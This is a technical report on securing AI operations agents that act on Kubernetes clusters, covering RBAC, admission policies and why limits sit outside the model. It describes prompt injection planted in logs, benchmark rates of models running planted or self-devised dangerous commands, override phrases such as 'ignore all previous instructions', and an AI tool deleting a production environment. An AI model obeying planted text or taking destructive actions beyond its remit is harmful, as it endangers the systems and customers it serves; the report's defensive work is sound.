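# Access controls and sandboxing for AI agents that operate Kubernetes clusters

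## Kubernetes, operations agents and the path of a request

Kubernetes is an open-source system that runs software across a group of machines, called a cluster, and keeps it running. Companies have begun to let AI agents work on their clusters, mostly to find out why something broke and in a few cases to repair it. These operations agents are language-model systems that read a cluster's state and telemetry (its logs, metrics and traces) and call tools to diagnose or change it. Access controls determine which of an agent's requests succeed, and sandboxing confines the code it runs. Engineers designed most of these controls for people and ordinary programs, before language models existed.

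Suppose a company wants an agent that can restart one failing service, "checkout", which takes payment in an online shop. The agent has to read something about checkout to tell when a restart is due, but a restart should be the only change it can make.

### One service in a cluster

A container is a program together with the files and libraries it needs. It runs separately from other programs on the same machine but shares that machine's kernel, the core of the operating system. Kubernetes runs containers in pods. Its documentation defines a pod as a group of one or more containers and the smallest unit that a user can deploy. The machines that run pods are called nodes. Checkout runs as four identical pods on several nodes, so losing one machine does not stop sales.

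An engineer creates those four pods by writing a Deployment, an object that states how many copies should exist and gives a template for them. A program called a controller then compares this desired state with the actual one and corrects any difference. If a pod fails, for example, Kubernetes starts a replacement. Changing what runs in a cluster therefore mostly means editing a written description, which controllers then carry out.

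Checkout's Deployment is in the namespace `production`. A namespace groups objects within a cluster, and many policies, including permissions and network rules, apply to one namespace at a time, according to Kubernetes' *Security*. The same namespace holds checkout's database password and payment provider key as Secrets, the object type for sensitive values. Kubernetes encodes Secrets in base64, which anyone can reverse, and stores them unencrypted unless an administrator turns encryption on.

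Kubernetes stores all these objects in a database called etcd. Requests to read or change them go through the API server, which exposes the Kubernetes HTTP interface. People usually reach the API server with kubectl, a command-line program. A program uses its own identity, called a service account, to call it.

### The agent's loop and its tools

An operations agent works in a loop. It receives a goal, such as an alert or a chat question, and the model picks a tool and fills in the arguments. Software around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input. These steps repeat until the model produces an answer or judges the goal met. The usual tools are a log store, a metrics database, the Kubernetes API and Git, where the team keeps its code and configuration.

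The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts Kubernetes, published one operations team's account of using this loop (CNCF, 2026). The team wanted to automate its first look at each alert, which had been taking fifteen to twenty minutes. The order of the agent's checks isn't scripted. If a pod restarts, the agent might start with the exit code, then pull logs from several clusters, then check processor load in Prometheus, a widely used metrics database.

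Suppose the newest release of checkout keeps objects in a cache that it never empties, so memory fills up and payments slow down. The agent receives the alert, sees memory rising in all four pods, finds no other fault in the logs, and restarts the service. Payments recover for a while. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly this case to point out that a restart may ease the symptom and leave the fault in place; the repair is to roll back the release. So an agent that is only allowed to restart checkout will sometimes provide only temporary relief, even when it works perfectly.

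*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026), a design paper that reports no measurements, identifies three properties of the agent loop that matter for security. Tool results re-enter the text that the model reads, so anything a tool returns can influence the next choice. The agent selects tools and arguments at run time. Some agents also keep notes between sessions, so a bad input can keep affecting them after the incident that introduced it is over. A Kubernetes controller also runs unattended, but an engineer can read its code and work out what it will do. That isn't possible with a model, whose actions also depend on what it has read.

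Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for discovering and calling tools offered by separate programs called MCP servers. An MCP server for Kubernetes might offer one tool that lists pods and another that restarts a Deployment. The server supplies a plain-language description of each tool and a schema for its arguments, and the model reads both when choosing a tool. MCP lets a team connect a new log store without rewriting the agent, but it also exposes the model to text from whoever runs the server.

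HolmesGPT is probably the easiest current example to inspect, because its code is open. The project's page, *AI Agent for Cloud Troubleshooting and Alert Investigation*, describes an agent that investigates problems, finds the root cause and suggests remedies. According to CNCF's *HolmesGPT agentic troubleshooting built for the cloud native era* (2026), it joined the CNCF Sandbox in October 2025, which is a category for early-stage projects and is unrelated to confining code. AURA, from the software vendor Mezmo, reads Kubernetes and Prometheus through read-only MCP servers, and each of its workers gets an explicit list of tools. Mezmo's *What an AI SRE agent actually finds* shows AURA on a disposable test cluster, so it isn't evidence of how the agent behaves in production. InfoQ's *Securing Autonomous AI Agents on Kubernetes* describes a third system, a diagnostic agent, from the perspective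 of the people who built it. That agent is allowed to restart a pod only after two phases in which it can change nothing, and at first only with an operator's explicit approval.

Most operations agents still make no changes themselves. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 language-model systems and classed 14 as copilots, whose advice a human carries out, and six as read-only investigators. The other two could make changes, but only within tight restrictions. The audit counts what each system did in its published evaluation, so commercial products may well go further. *KubeIntellect* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini, 2025) describes a research prototype built to cover the whole Kubernetes API, including deletion, changes to access rights and commands inside running containers. When no existing tool fits a request, the prototype writes a new one in Python. The checkout agent, which has very limited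 write access, falls between the read-only systems and this prototype.

### The path of "restart checkout"

Kubernetes has no restart operation. Seyedkazemi Ardebili and Bartolini list "restart" among the API's verbs, but Kubernetes' *Well-Known Labels, Annotations and Taints* explains that the command `kubectl rollout restart` in fact patches the pod template with an annotation, a small piece of attached metadata, that holds the current time. Reduced to its essentials, the request looks like this:

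```
PATCH Deployment "checkout" in namespace "production"

spec:
  template:
    metadata:
      annotations:
        kubectl.kubernetes.io/restartedAt: "2026-10-07T02:14:00Z"
```

Kubernetes' *Deployments* states that a Deployment replaces its pods if and only if its template changes. A new timestamp changes the template, so it triggers the replacement even though checkout itself doesn't use the timestamp. Adding the same annotation to a single pod has no effect.

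The agent's tool sends the patch to the API server over an encrypted connection, along with a token for the agent's service account. The next step, according to the Kubernetes documentation, is authentication, which establishes who is calling. The server checks the token's signature and expiry, among other things, and derives a username such as `system:serviceaccount:agents:checkout-agent`. If it cannot identify the caller, it rejects the request with status code 401.

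The server next checks authorization, usually with role-based access control (RBAC). It looks for a policy that allows this user to apply the verb `patch` to this object in this namespace, and returns a 403 error if there is none. It does not consider the patch's contents at this step.

Admission is the first check that examines the object's contents. Admission controllers are modules that can inspect the new version of the object, and modify or reject it, before the server stores it. Any one of them can stop a request, whereas a request passes authorization as long as one authorization module allows it. Admission does not apply to requests that only read, so an attempt to read checkout's database password goes through only the first two checks, and an administrator has to use permissions to prevent it.

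After admission, the server validates the object and writes it to etcd. The Deployment's controller then detects that the template has changed and begins replacing pods. By default, it keeps at least three of checkout's four pods available and creates no more than one extra. If the new pods fail to start, the controller stops the rollout before it has removed all the old ones, so a restart is among the mildest changes to a production system.

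| Step | For "restart checkout" | Controls that act there |
|---|---|---|
| The agent calls a tool | Name of the tool, the Deployment and the namespace | Tool gateway and its policy engine, human approval, caps on actions and spending |
| The call crosses the network | Connection from the agent to a tool or to the API server | Network rules |
| Authentication | Token for the agent's service account | Service accounts, credential isolation |
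| Authorization | `patch` on a Deployment in `production` | RBAC |
| Admission | The Deployment as it would look after the patch | Admission policies |
| Storage, then controllers | New template, then new pods | No further check on the agent; the audit log records its request |

The tool gateway in the first row is a proxy that sits between the agent and its tools, checks each call and can refuse it. The table omits sandboxes because they confine code, such as a diagnostic script the agent has written, rather than requests.

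The agent can replace every checkout pod without any permission over pods, because the controllers replace them under their own authority. A patch that swaps checkout's container image for a different program uses the same verb on the same object as the restart, so authentication and authorization treat the two alike. Only a control that examines the contents of the change can allow the restart and block the image swap.

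### Acting on a cluster and running inside one

This report covers agents that act *on* a Kubernetes cluster, wherever they run. Their tools can read or change the cluster's objects. Writers on the security of agents and Kubernetes often fail to distinguish them from agents that run *inside* a cluster, as programs in a pod. A customer-service chatbot may run inside a shop's cluster with no permission to read or change its objects, while an agent on an engineer's laptop may have full rights over the production cluster.

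In practice the two often coincide. The diagnostic agent that InfoQ covers starts each investigation as a separate Kubernetes Job, an object for work that runs once and ends, so it runs inside the system it examines. Its builders chose separate Jobs so that an investigation that uses too much memory cannot take down the others. Running inside the cluster also creates ways around the path in the table above. By default Kubernetes gives every pod a token for its service account, and anyone who takes over the agent's process can use that token without going through the agent's tools. The pod may also have a network path to checkout's database. And code that the agent writes and runs in an ordinary container shares a kernel with every other container on the node.

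### What is at risk, and where harm comes from

Podala Narasimha lists five assets. The most obvious is the integrity and availability of what runs in the cluster, which in this case determines whether customers can pay. The second is the credentials that the agent or its tools can reach, such as the payment provider's key. The third is the confidential data that the tools expose, including logs, since programs write all sorts of things to them, even customers' addresses. The last two are the agent's own memory and the audit trail that links each action to whoever requested it. Money probably belongs on the list too, since the same paper's table of threats includes a runaway loop that exhausts a budget.

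Harm to any of these can start with prompt injection, in which someone plants text where the agent will read it. The attacker doesn't necessarily need access to the cluster. For example, a customer could type an instruction into an order's delivery notes. Checkout logs the order, and the agent reads the log while looking for the cause of an error. A malicious tool is a more direct route. Anyone who operates or compromises an MCP server can return false results, or rewrite a tool's description after the company has approved it.

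The third source is a user who asks the agent for something beyond that user's own authority. Suppose a support employee has no rights on the cluster but may chat with the agent, and asks it to print the payment key "for debugging". If the agent's service account can read Secrets, the request may succeed. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a program that is induced to use its authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Podala Narasimha also counts malicious generated code as a separate attacker capability, but describes it as a consequence of planted text or a bad tool, so it is not a new source.

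The last source is plain error, which involves no adversary. The agent may misread a graph and restart the wrong service, or set the number of copies to zero when it meant only to reduce it. It may also stay within its permission to restart checkout and still get caught in a loop: a restart empties checkout's caches, the service responds slowly without them, the slow responses trigger an alert, and the alert prompts another restart.

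## Why the limits are placed outside the model

Planted text, a malicious tool, an overreaching user and plain error all do harm in the same way: they change which tool the agent calls, or the arguments it fills in. A company can try to make the agent choose better, with a stronger model and firmer instructions, or it can restrict what any choice can bring about. Podala Narasimha argues for restriction, on the principle that the model is not a security boundary, meaning a point where a system reliably stops anyone who lacks permission to pass. The argument has four premises:

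1. To do its job, the agent has to read text that outsiders can write.
2. Models sometimes act on such text.
3. Models also make harmful mistakes when nobody is attacking.
4. A check that runs outside the agent's process holds whatever the model has decided.

If all four are true, a company that needs a guarantee about what its agent cannot do has to get that guarantee from outside the model.

### Text that outsiders can write

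An attacker can get text into checkout's logs, as with the delivery note, by making a request fail, because error messages usually quote the input that caused them. *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that automates an attack relying on this. The tool sends requests that a website can't fulfil, such as a request to follow a user who doesn't exist, with the attacker's text in place of the username. The log then records that no such user is registered, and quotes the text. In the paper's test set-up, more than 100 errors within a minute raised an alert, so the requests that planted the text could also start the agent that would read it.

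The checkout agent needs logs, but it may not need the parts that customers wrote. Pasquini and colleagues also tested this. They ran their attack tool against each application with a harmless marker string, noted which telemetry fields contained the marker, and built a filter that replaces the contents of those fields with labels such as "User#12". With the filter in place, every attack failed. The filter barely affected the agent's usefulness. On 12 troubleshooting tasks, each run three times with no attack, the agent succeeded in 17 of 36 runs with the filter and 18 without it.

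So the first premise is weaker than it looks, though the test was easy for the filter. The 12 tasks involve only two kinds of fault, a wrong network port and a missing database user, and neither depends on what a customer typed. An agent that can't see delivery notes would struggle to find out why checkout crashes only on notes that contain a particular character. The filter also misses any field that the set-up run failed to discover, and it doesn't protect against a malicious tool. In any case, the filter is a control outside the model.

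### How often models obey planted text

*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how often models run commands planted in cloud logs. The benchmark has 42 entries, 32 containing an attack and 10 harmless, spread over application logs, error reports, build output and similar records. Some attacks use phrases like "SYSTEM OVERRIDE", while others imitate a company's repair instructions. Shah gave eight models tools for reading the records and running commands, then intercepted every command so nothing ran. Each model saw each entry five times under each of three prompts, which makes 160 attack trials per model and prompt.

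The main prompt told the model it could run commands to investigate and fix problems. A second version also told it to report findings and not execute any fixes. The first two columns of figures below give the share of trials in which the first dangerous command matched the planted one word for word. The last column gives the share of trials on harmless records in which the model ran any dangerous command under the main prompt.

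| Model | Planted command, main prompt | Planted command, "do not execute" | Dangerous command, harmless records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.2% | 30.0% | 44% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.8% | 1.9% | 2% |
| GPT-4o | 52.5% | 0.0% | 2% |
| Qwen3 Coder Next | 33.1% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Devstral 2 123B | 15.6% | 0.0% | 4% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.9% | 0.0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.8% | 0.6% | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0% |

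Adding one sentence to the prompt removed most of the problem for seven of the eight models. The sentence is easy to add, and any read-only agent's prompt should probably include it. But the checkout agent is supposed to carry out a fix, so its prompt can't include that sentence.

Sonnet never copied the planted command in 160 trials, but the 95% confidence interval still allows a true rate of up to 2.3%. It also ran dangerous commands it had devised itself in 19.4% of the attack trials, compared with none of 50 trials on harmless records, so the planted text apparently affected its behaviour. Noticing an attack didn't always stop a model from acting on it. Gemini once flagged a payload as suspicious and removed the web address that would have received stolen data, but still ran the rest of the command, which changed a production setting.

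Shah also tested commercial filters that scan text for injections before a model reads it. Microsoft's caught one of the 32 attacks and Google's caught none. Amazon's doesn't inspect tool results. An open-source classifier caught one attack and wrongly flagged a harmless record. The filters that inspected the text detected the same payloads once Shah removed the surrounding log formatting, whose timestamps and service names had been enough to make the attacks look like routine output.

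These rates probably overstate the danger to a well-built agent, because Shah's agents could run any shell command and several of the models were more than a year old when he tested them in April 2026. He also wrote the payloads by hand and used simple text patterns to classify commands as dangerous or safe.

Pasquini and colleagues instead planted a false explanation of the fault, together with a plausible repair. In one log entry, they blamed the errors on an outdated web server and recommended upgrading it from a software source that the attacker controls. They tested three such harmful repairs on three demonstration applications, including an online shop, using two agent designs and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times, and the agent settled on the attacker's repair in about 90% of the 180 trials. The agents sometimes made the repair more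 convincing by adding true details, such as the exact version of the server.

Ordinary "ignore all previous instructions" injections never worked in the same set-up, and the agent identified about half of them as malicious. Two detectors, from Microsoft and Meta, missed every false explanation, and a third caught 15%. Better training can teach a model to disregard instructions that appear in data, but an operations agent has to draw conclusions from data, and a false explanation can lead it to a wrong one. Both OpenAI models are old, and GPT-4.1 did somewhat better than GPT-4o, so the 90% figure doesn't measure how current agents would perform.

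### Mistakes with no attacker present

The last column of the LogJack table shows results for records that nobody had tampered with. Some of these records described incidents that engineers had already resolved and listed the commands the engineers had used. Llama ran a dangerous command in 22 of 50 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in nine. A few of these commands may have been reasonable repairs, since the prompt invited the models to fix things, but repeating a finished repair on a live system can easily cause a new incident. No model ran a dangerous command on an untampered record when instructed not to execute fixes.

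The best-known outage of this kind happened at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, in December 2025. According to The Standard's summary of a Financial Times report, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, make changes to a system that customers used. The tool decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and the outage lasted 13 hours. Neither the report nor Amazon suggests that an attacker was involved or mentions Kubernetes.

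Amazon's published reply attributes the interruption to "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls" and says that it affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it and has since made peer review mandatory for production access. It also calls the Financial Times's claim of a second AWS outage entirely false. The Decoder reports that Amazon told the newspaper that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. GeekWire points out that the original story already contained the core of this defence.

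The two accounts differ over whom to blame but are compatible on what happened. Amazon argues that any tool or manual action could have caused the same outage. That supports putting limits outside the model, because a narrower role would have stopped the deletion whether a person or a program had requested it. Amazon also says it has no evidence that mistakes are more common with AI tools, which may be true, but the role was still too broad.

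One outage isn't enough to estimate how often agents cause damage. Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage without an attacker, but Cyera sells security products for AI, and estimating a failure rate also requires the number of runs that went well.

### What a check outside the model guarantees

When the agent tries to patch checkout, the API server receives a token and a patch. The request doesn't include the model's reasoning, so a log entry that persuades the model can't influence the server's authorization decision. If no rule allows the agent's service account to delete a Deployment, the deletion fails, whether the model attempted it because of an attack, a mistake or a judgment that it would help.

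An instruction in the prompt, by contrast, works only if it stays in the model's context and the model follows it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) collects evidence on how fragile this is. In one study it cites, between 84% and 96% of the security rules in agents' instruction files had no matching control in the software around the model. Another study examined compaction, in which that software summarizes a long session to save space. The summaries kept on average only 17% of the constraints that users had stated. An agent told at the start to restart only checkout might, a few hours into an incident, be working from a summary that omits this limit. Extracting the constraints in a separate step preserved most of them, but the model still has to follow them.

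Podala Narasimha assumes, for design purposes, that once an injection succeeds, the attacker controls every later choice of tool and argument. An engineer can then ask what the worst sequence of permitted calls would do, without estimating how likely the model is to misbehave. If the agent can only restart checkout, the worst outcome is repeated restarts, but if it can patch any part of checkout's Deployment, the attacker can have their own program take payments.

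The guarantee holds only if the agent has no other route to the same effect, such as a second token with wider rights. The agent must also be unable to edit the rule, so Shah and Kathrotia want approvals and audit logs stored where the agent can't modify them. The check shouldn't depend on another language model reading the same logs, since one planted entry could mislead both models. Somebody also has to write the rule correctly, which is where Amazon's access controls failed. Podala Narasimha's architecture checks each change twice, at a tool gateway and again at admission, partly so that one badly written rule isn't enough to cause harm.

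### The objection from better models

Models have become much harder to hijack, which is the best reason to doubt that the limits need to be outside the model. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, failed in all 129 browser test scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8.

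Rules set outside the model are crude. In the memory-leak case, a rule that allows only restarts blocks the rollback that checkout needs. A capable model could tell whether to restart or roll back. Companies give experienced engineers broad rights because they trust their judgement, and it seems arbitrary to refuse the same rights to a model with a lower error rate.

Part of the reply is arithmetic. If a single attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and *n* attempts are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success is

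1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Attempts are independent if each has the same chance of success regardless of how the others went. Several published results can help check whether this holds. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) gives figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives them for an older Anthropic model, and VentureBeat gives them for Opus 4.6 operating a graphical interface without extra safeguards.

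| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

The formula overstates the risk every time. A likely reason is that the single-attempt rate averages easy and hard cases, and repeating an attack doesn't help where the model is immune to it. Even so, the measured rates climb steeply with repeated attempts. For Opus 5, 2.0% within 15 attempts corresponds to about 0.13% per attempt if the attempts are independent. At that rate, an attacker who got 500 planted entries in front of the agent would have a 49% chance of at least one success. The true figure is probably lower, for the same reason, although an attacker who learns from each failure could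 do better than one who repeats the same attack. Each attempt against the checkout agent may require only one failed web request.

Every run is a chance for ordinary error. If an agent handles 20 alerts a day and makes a harmful mistake in one run out of a thousand, it will make about seven a year. These may well cluster, because a fault that causes one mistake will tend to cause more until someone repairs it.

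A benchmark score also may not carry over to a company's own agent. VentureBeat reports that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but 57.1% of attacks in the graphical setting had succeeded by the 200th attempt, even with safeguards on. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI found low failure rates for GPT-5.6 when attackers typed into the chat and higher ones when the attack arrived through tools and outside content, which is how it would reach an operations agent. Developers also differ in what they publish. In VentureBeat's comparison, Anthropic reported results for four settings, OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for Gemini 3.x.

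A permission that covers only checkout also has the same effect whichever model the agent uses. Companies switch models often, for price as much as for quality, and switching doesn't reliably improve resistance to attack. In LogJack, Claude Opus 4.6 ran planted commands and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol was about as vulnerable as its predecessor within 15 attempts, and Luna, a variant of the same generation, was more than twice as vulnerable, at 43.9%.

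The objection that the limits are crude is right. Podala Narasimha concedes that a policy can't judge whether a permitted action is wise, so a company still needs a good model to decide when a restart makes sense. But the numbers don't support relying on the model alone to prevent harms the company can't accept even once, such as a stranger's program handling payments. Similarly, according to Schneier on Security, injection is impossible to prevent in general, but blocking it in specific cases is getting much better.

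### Three properties that should not coincide

If some injections will succeed, the design of the agent determines how much they achieve. Podala Narasimha uses a principle that he credits to the software developer Simon Willison, and to Meta, which turned it into a rule for agents. Serious harm usually requires one session to combine three properties:

- exposure to untrusted input
- access to sensitive data or privileged actions
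- the ability to communicate with the outside or to change something

A successful injection can do much less if the agent lacks exposure to untrusted input, access to sensitive data, or a way to communicate outward. Suppose the checkout agent reads logs that contain customers' addresses and also has a tool for fetching web pages. A planted log entry could lead it to request a page on the attacker's server with the addresses in the link. Without the web tool, the agent might still follow the planted instructions, but it would have no obvious way to send the addresses out. In a cluster, the company can restrict untrusted input through the choice of tools, sensitive access through permissions and the placement of Secrets, and outward communication through network rules.

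The principle works well for data theft but less well for restarts. Restarting a production service is both a privileged action and a change, so the narrow permission to restart checkout is enough to give an agent that reads customer-written logs all three properties. Podala Narasimha allows this combination only with human approval, and his example architecture holds production restarts until an engineer agrees. That seems strict for an action that leaves at least three of four pods running, provided something else limits how often the agent can repeat it. Counting properties helps a company find risks, but it still has to work out how much damage each one could do.

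Podala Narasimha also suggests dividing the work between two agents. One reads the raw logs and has no tools that change anything and no outside connection. The other plans the actions and receives only the reader's summary, marked as quoted data. This would make it harder for a planted command to reach the agent that can act on it. A false diagnosis such as "the web server is outdated" could still get through, because the reader's job is to pass on such findings. The planning agent therefore needs its own limits.

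## Default deny in cluster permissions

Under default deny, a system refuses every request that isn't explicitly allowed. The Kubernetes API server works this way. According to Kubernetes' *Authorization*, the server passes each request to one or more authorization modules in order, and each module can return "allow", "deny" or "no opinion". The first allow or deny is final. If every module returns "no opinion", the server refuses the request with a 403 error. A new service account therefore has almost no permissions. It can look up which kinds of object exist, but it can't read an application's logs or restart anything.

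Least privilege means granting an agent only the permissions its job requires. Default deny does not ensure this, because an administrator can still grant an agent every permission in the cluster.

A blocklist is the opposite of default deny because it allows everything except what it names. The difference matters most when something new appears. Suppose the company installs a backup product that adds a new kind of object, "Restore", and creating one overwrites a database. Under default deny, the checkout agent can't create a Restore until somebody grants that permission, whereas a blocklist allows it until somebody remembers to forbid it.

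Administrators can accidentally lose the protection of default deny. A rule with the wildcard `*` as its resource name covers kinds of object that don't exist yet, so an agent with that rule could use Restore objects as soon as that kind was installed. Every request also succeeds if the server runs AlwaysAllow, a module intended for testing, alongside RBAC, because RBAC never explicitly denies a request.

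### Rules that only add

RBAC uses four kinds of object. A Role lists permissions within one namespace. A ClusterRole lists permissions without being tied to a namespace, and can also cover objects outside any namespace, such as nodes. A RoleBinding grants a role to users, groups or service accounts in one namespace, and a ClusterRoleBinding grants a ClusterRole across the whole cluster. Kubernetes' *Using RBAC Authorization* describes permissions as "purely additive", with no deny rules.

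An agent's authority is therefore the union of everything its bindings grant. If *B*(*a*) is the set of bindings that name agent *a* or a group it belongs to, and *P*(*b*) is the set of permissions that binding *b* grants, then

authority(*a*) = ⋃ *P*(*b*), taken over every *b* in *B*(*a*)

Another binding can only add to the agent's permissions. An administrator who wants the agent to read everything in `production` except Secrets has to list every other kind of object, because there is no way to write the exception. To take a permission away, the administrator has to find every binding that grants it.

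Some of those bindings may cover the agent without naming it. Every service account belongs to a group for its namespace and a group for the whole cluster, so an old binding for "all service accounts" also covers an agent created today. The built-in roles `view`, `edit` and `admin` can also gain permissions, because Kubernetes assembles them from all ClusterRoles that have certain labels, and a newly installed product may add its own. An agent bound to one of these roles then gains the same permissions, although nobody has edited its binding.

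A company that needs to deny requests explicitly can place another authorization module ahead of RBAC. The Kubernetes design proposal *KEP-3221* set out a configuration format that makes this easier. Such a module could deny every request for Secrets from accounts in the `agents` namespace, whatever RBAC allows. It wouldn't stop a caller in the built-in group `system:masters`, whose members bypass both RBAC and these external modules, so no agent should have credentials from that group.

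### A read-only role for the checkout agent

The following Role and RoleBinding let the checkout agent read pods, their logs and Deployments in `production`.

```
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: Role
metadata:
  name: checkout-reader
  namespace: production
rules:
- apiGroups: [""]
  resources: ["pods", "pods/log"]
  verbs: ["get", "list"]
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
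  verbs: ["get", "list"]
---
apiVersion: rbac.authorization.k8s.io/v1
kind: RoleBinding
metadata:
  name: checkout-agent-reads
  namespace: production
subjects:
- kind: ServiceAccount
  name: checkout-agent
  namespace: agents
roleRef:
  kind: Role
  name: checkout-reader
  apiGroup: rbac.authorization.k8s.io
```

The empty string in the first rule stands for Kubernetes' core API group, which contains pods and Secrets. Deployments belong to the `apps` group. The agent's account is in the `agents` namespace, but the permissions apply in `production` because the binding is there.

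An agent might request a checkout pod's log and then, because of an entry planted in that log, request the database password. The API server breaks each request into attributes and looks for a rule that matches all of them.

| Attribute | Reading a pod's log | Reading the database password |
|---|---|---|
| User | `system:serviceaccount:agents:checkout-agent` | `system:serviceaccount:agents:checkout-agent` |
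| Verb | `get` | `get` |
| API group | core | core |
| Resource | `pods` | `secrets` |
| Subresource | `log` | none |
| Namespace | `production` | `production` |
| Matching rule | the first | none |
| Result | allowed | 403 Forbidden |

When Kubernetes refuses a request, it returns an error message that explains why. In an example from Kubernetes (2017), the message shows that user "dave" cannot list Deployments in the namespace "prod". The agent's tool can pass the message to the model, so the agent can tell an engineer which permission it lacked.

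The Role still grants more than the job requires, because it covers the logs of every pod in `production`. RBAC can restrict a rule to particular objects with a list called `resourceNames`, but a Deployment's pods get new names each time it replaces them, and RBAC can't select pods by label. To limit the agent to checkout's logs, the company would have to move checkout to its own namespace.

Under default deny, mistakes in resource names are mostly harmless. The command for reading logs is `kubectl logs`, so an administrator might well write `logs` as the resource, but in the API logs are a subresource of pods called `pods/log`. A rule for `logs` matches no request and grants nothing, and a rule for `pods` alone doesn't include the logs either. The agent fails the first time it tries to read logs, and somebody corrects the rule. On a blocklist, the same mistake would leave the logs open and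 cause no error that might reveal it.

Omitting a restriction is dangerous because it can grant more access than intended. A rule without `resourceNames` covers every object of its kind, so an administrator who forgets that field when granting access to one Deployment grants access to all Deployments in the namespace. Similarly, an administrator who attaches a ClusterRole with a ClusterRoleBinding, when a RoleBinding would do, grants its permissions in every namespace.

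### Why RBAC cannot grant the restart alone

To restart checkout, the agent needs one more rule:

```
- apiGroups: ["apps"]
  resources: ["deployments"]
  resourceNames: ["checkout"]
  verbs: ["patch"]
```

An agent needs permission to patch a workload in order to restart it, and RBAC cannot limit that permission to particular fields. The restart command only writes a new timestamp, but the agent can use the same permission to send a patch that changes the container image, the Secrets that the pods mount or the service account they run under.

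No set of RBAC rules can separate the restart from these other changes:

1. An authorization module sees who is calling, the verb, the API group, the resource and subresource, the namespace and the object's name. It doesn't see the body of the request.
2. Its decision depends only on those attributes and on the rules in force.
3. The restart and the image swap have the same attributes: the agent's account, `patch`, `apps`, `deployments`, no subresource, `production` and `checkout`. They differ only in the body.
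4. Any set of rules therefore allows both or neither.

The argument applies equally to RBAC and to an external authorization module that a company writes, as long as the module receives only these attributes.

*KEP-5681* (Käldström, 2025) explains why Kubernetes withholds the request body during authorization. Some requests have no body. Decoding the body of a request that the server will refuse would waste resources, and attackers could exploit that to overload the server. Admission controllers may also modify the object several times after authorization, so an authorizer would be evaluating a version that Kubernetes might never store.

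The extra rule undermines the read-only Role. The agent still can't read the database password directly, but it can make checkout's pods run another program with that Secret mounted. It can also run the pods under any service account in `production`. If a deployment tool there has rights over the whole cluster, an attacker who controls the agent can obtain those rights. For this reason, Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* advises treating boundaries within a namespace as weak.

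Kubernetes RBAC can isolate an operation that has its own subresource, but restarting a Deployment doesn't have one. Scaling uses `deployments/scale`, so an administrator can let an agent change the number of checkout pods without letting it edit their template. OpenShift, Red Hat's commercial version of Kubernetes, has an older object called DeploymentConfig. A user with `create` on `deploymentconfigs/instantiate` can start a rollout without permission to edit that object, but the API is now deprecated. A customer who wanted to grant only "rollout restart" on ordinary Deployments learned that it wasn't possible. The resulting feature request, Red Hat's *rollout permission for Deployment*, is marked unresolved and has no votes.

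A company can get close to a restart-only permission by letting the agent evict pods. Evicting a pod deletes it, and the Deployment then starts a replacement from the unchanged template. The permission for this is `create` on `pods/eviction`, which gives no power over images or Secrets. An eviction fails if it would breach the service's disruption budget, which sets how many pods must stay up. If checkout's budget is three, an attacker who controlled the agent could evict its pods repeatedly but couldn't use evictions to take them all down at once. This only works if checkout has its own namespace, because RBAC can't limit evictions to pods whose names keep changing.

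Otherwise the company has to grant `patch` and add an admission policy that rejects every change except the new timestamp. Käldström criticises this arrangement, in which administrators grant too much in one system and take it back in another. They have to remember to add the restriction and activate it before the grant, or the excess permission is available until they do. He proposes letting an authorizer return "allow, if" with a condition that the server checks once the final object is available. The checkout agent's condition might be that only the restart annotation changes.

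Companies can't rely on this feature yet. In March, Láznička and Käldström (2026) listed it in *SIG Auth* as an early-stage feature for version 1.36, but Käldström's proposal now targets 1.37. A draft of Kubernetes' *Authorization* for that version describes it as alpha and disabled by default. The feature also applies only to requests that go through admission, so it wouldn't help restrict which logs an agent reads.

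### Permissions that imply others

Other permissions, like patching a Deployment, grant more access than their names suggest. Most of the following come from Kubernetes' good-practice guide. Podala Narasimha's framework adds `pods/exec`, which it excludes for agents because that permission offers a direct path to further privileges.

| Permission | What it also gives |
|---|---|
| `list` or `watch` on Secrets | The full contents of every Secret returned, as with `get` |
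| `create` on pods, or on objects that create pods | The Secrets, settings and storage that pods in the namespace can mount, and the authority of any service account there |
| `pods/exec` | Commands inside a running container, with access to whatever that container can reach |
| `get` on `nodes/proxy` | Commands in every pod on the node, without admission checks or audit records |
| `impersonate` | The rights of the accounts the holder may impersonate |
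| `bind` | The ability to assign roles that contain permissions the holder lacks |
| `escalate` | The ability to write roles that contain permissions the holder lacks |
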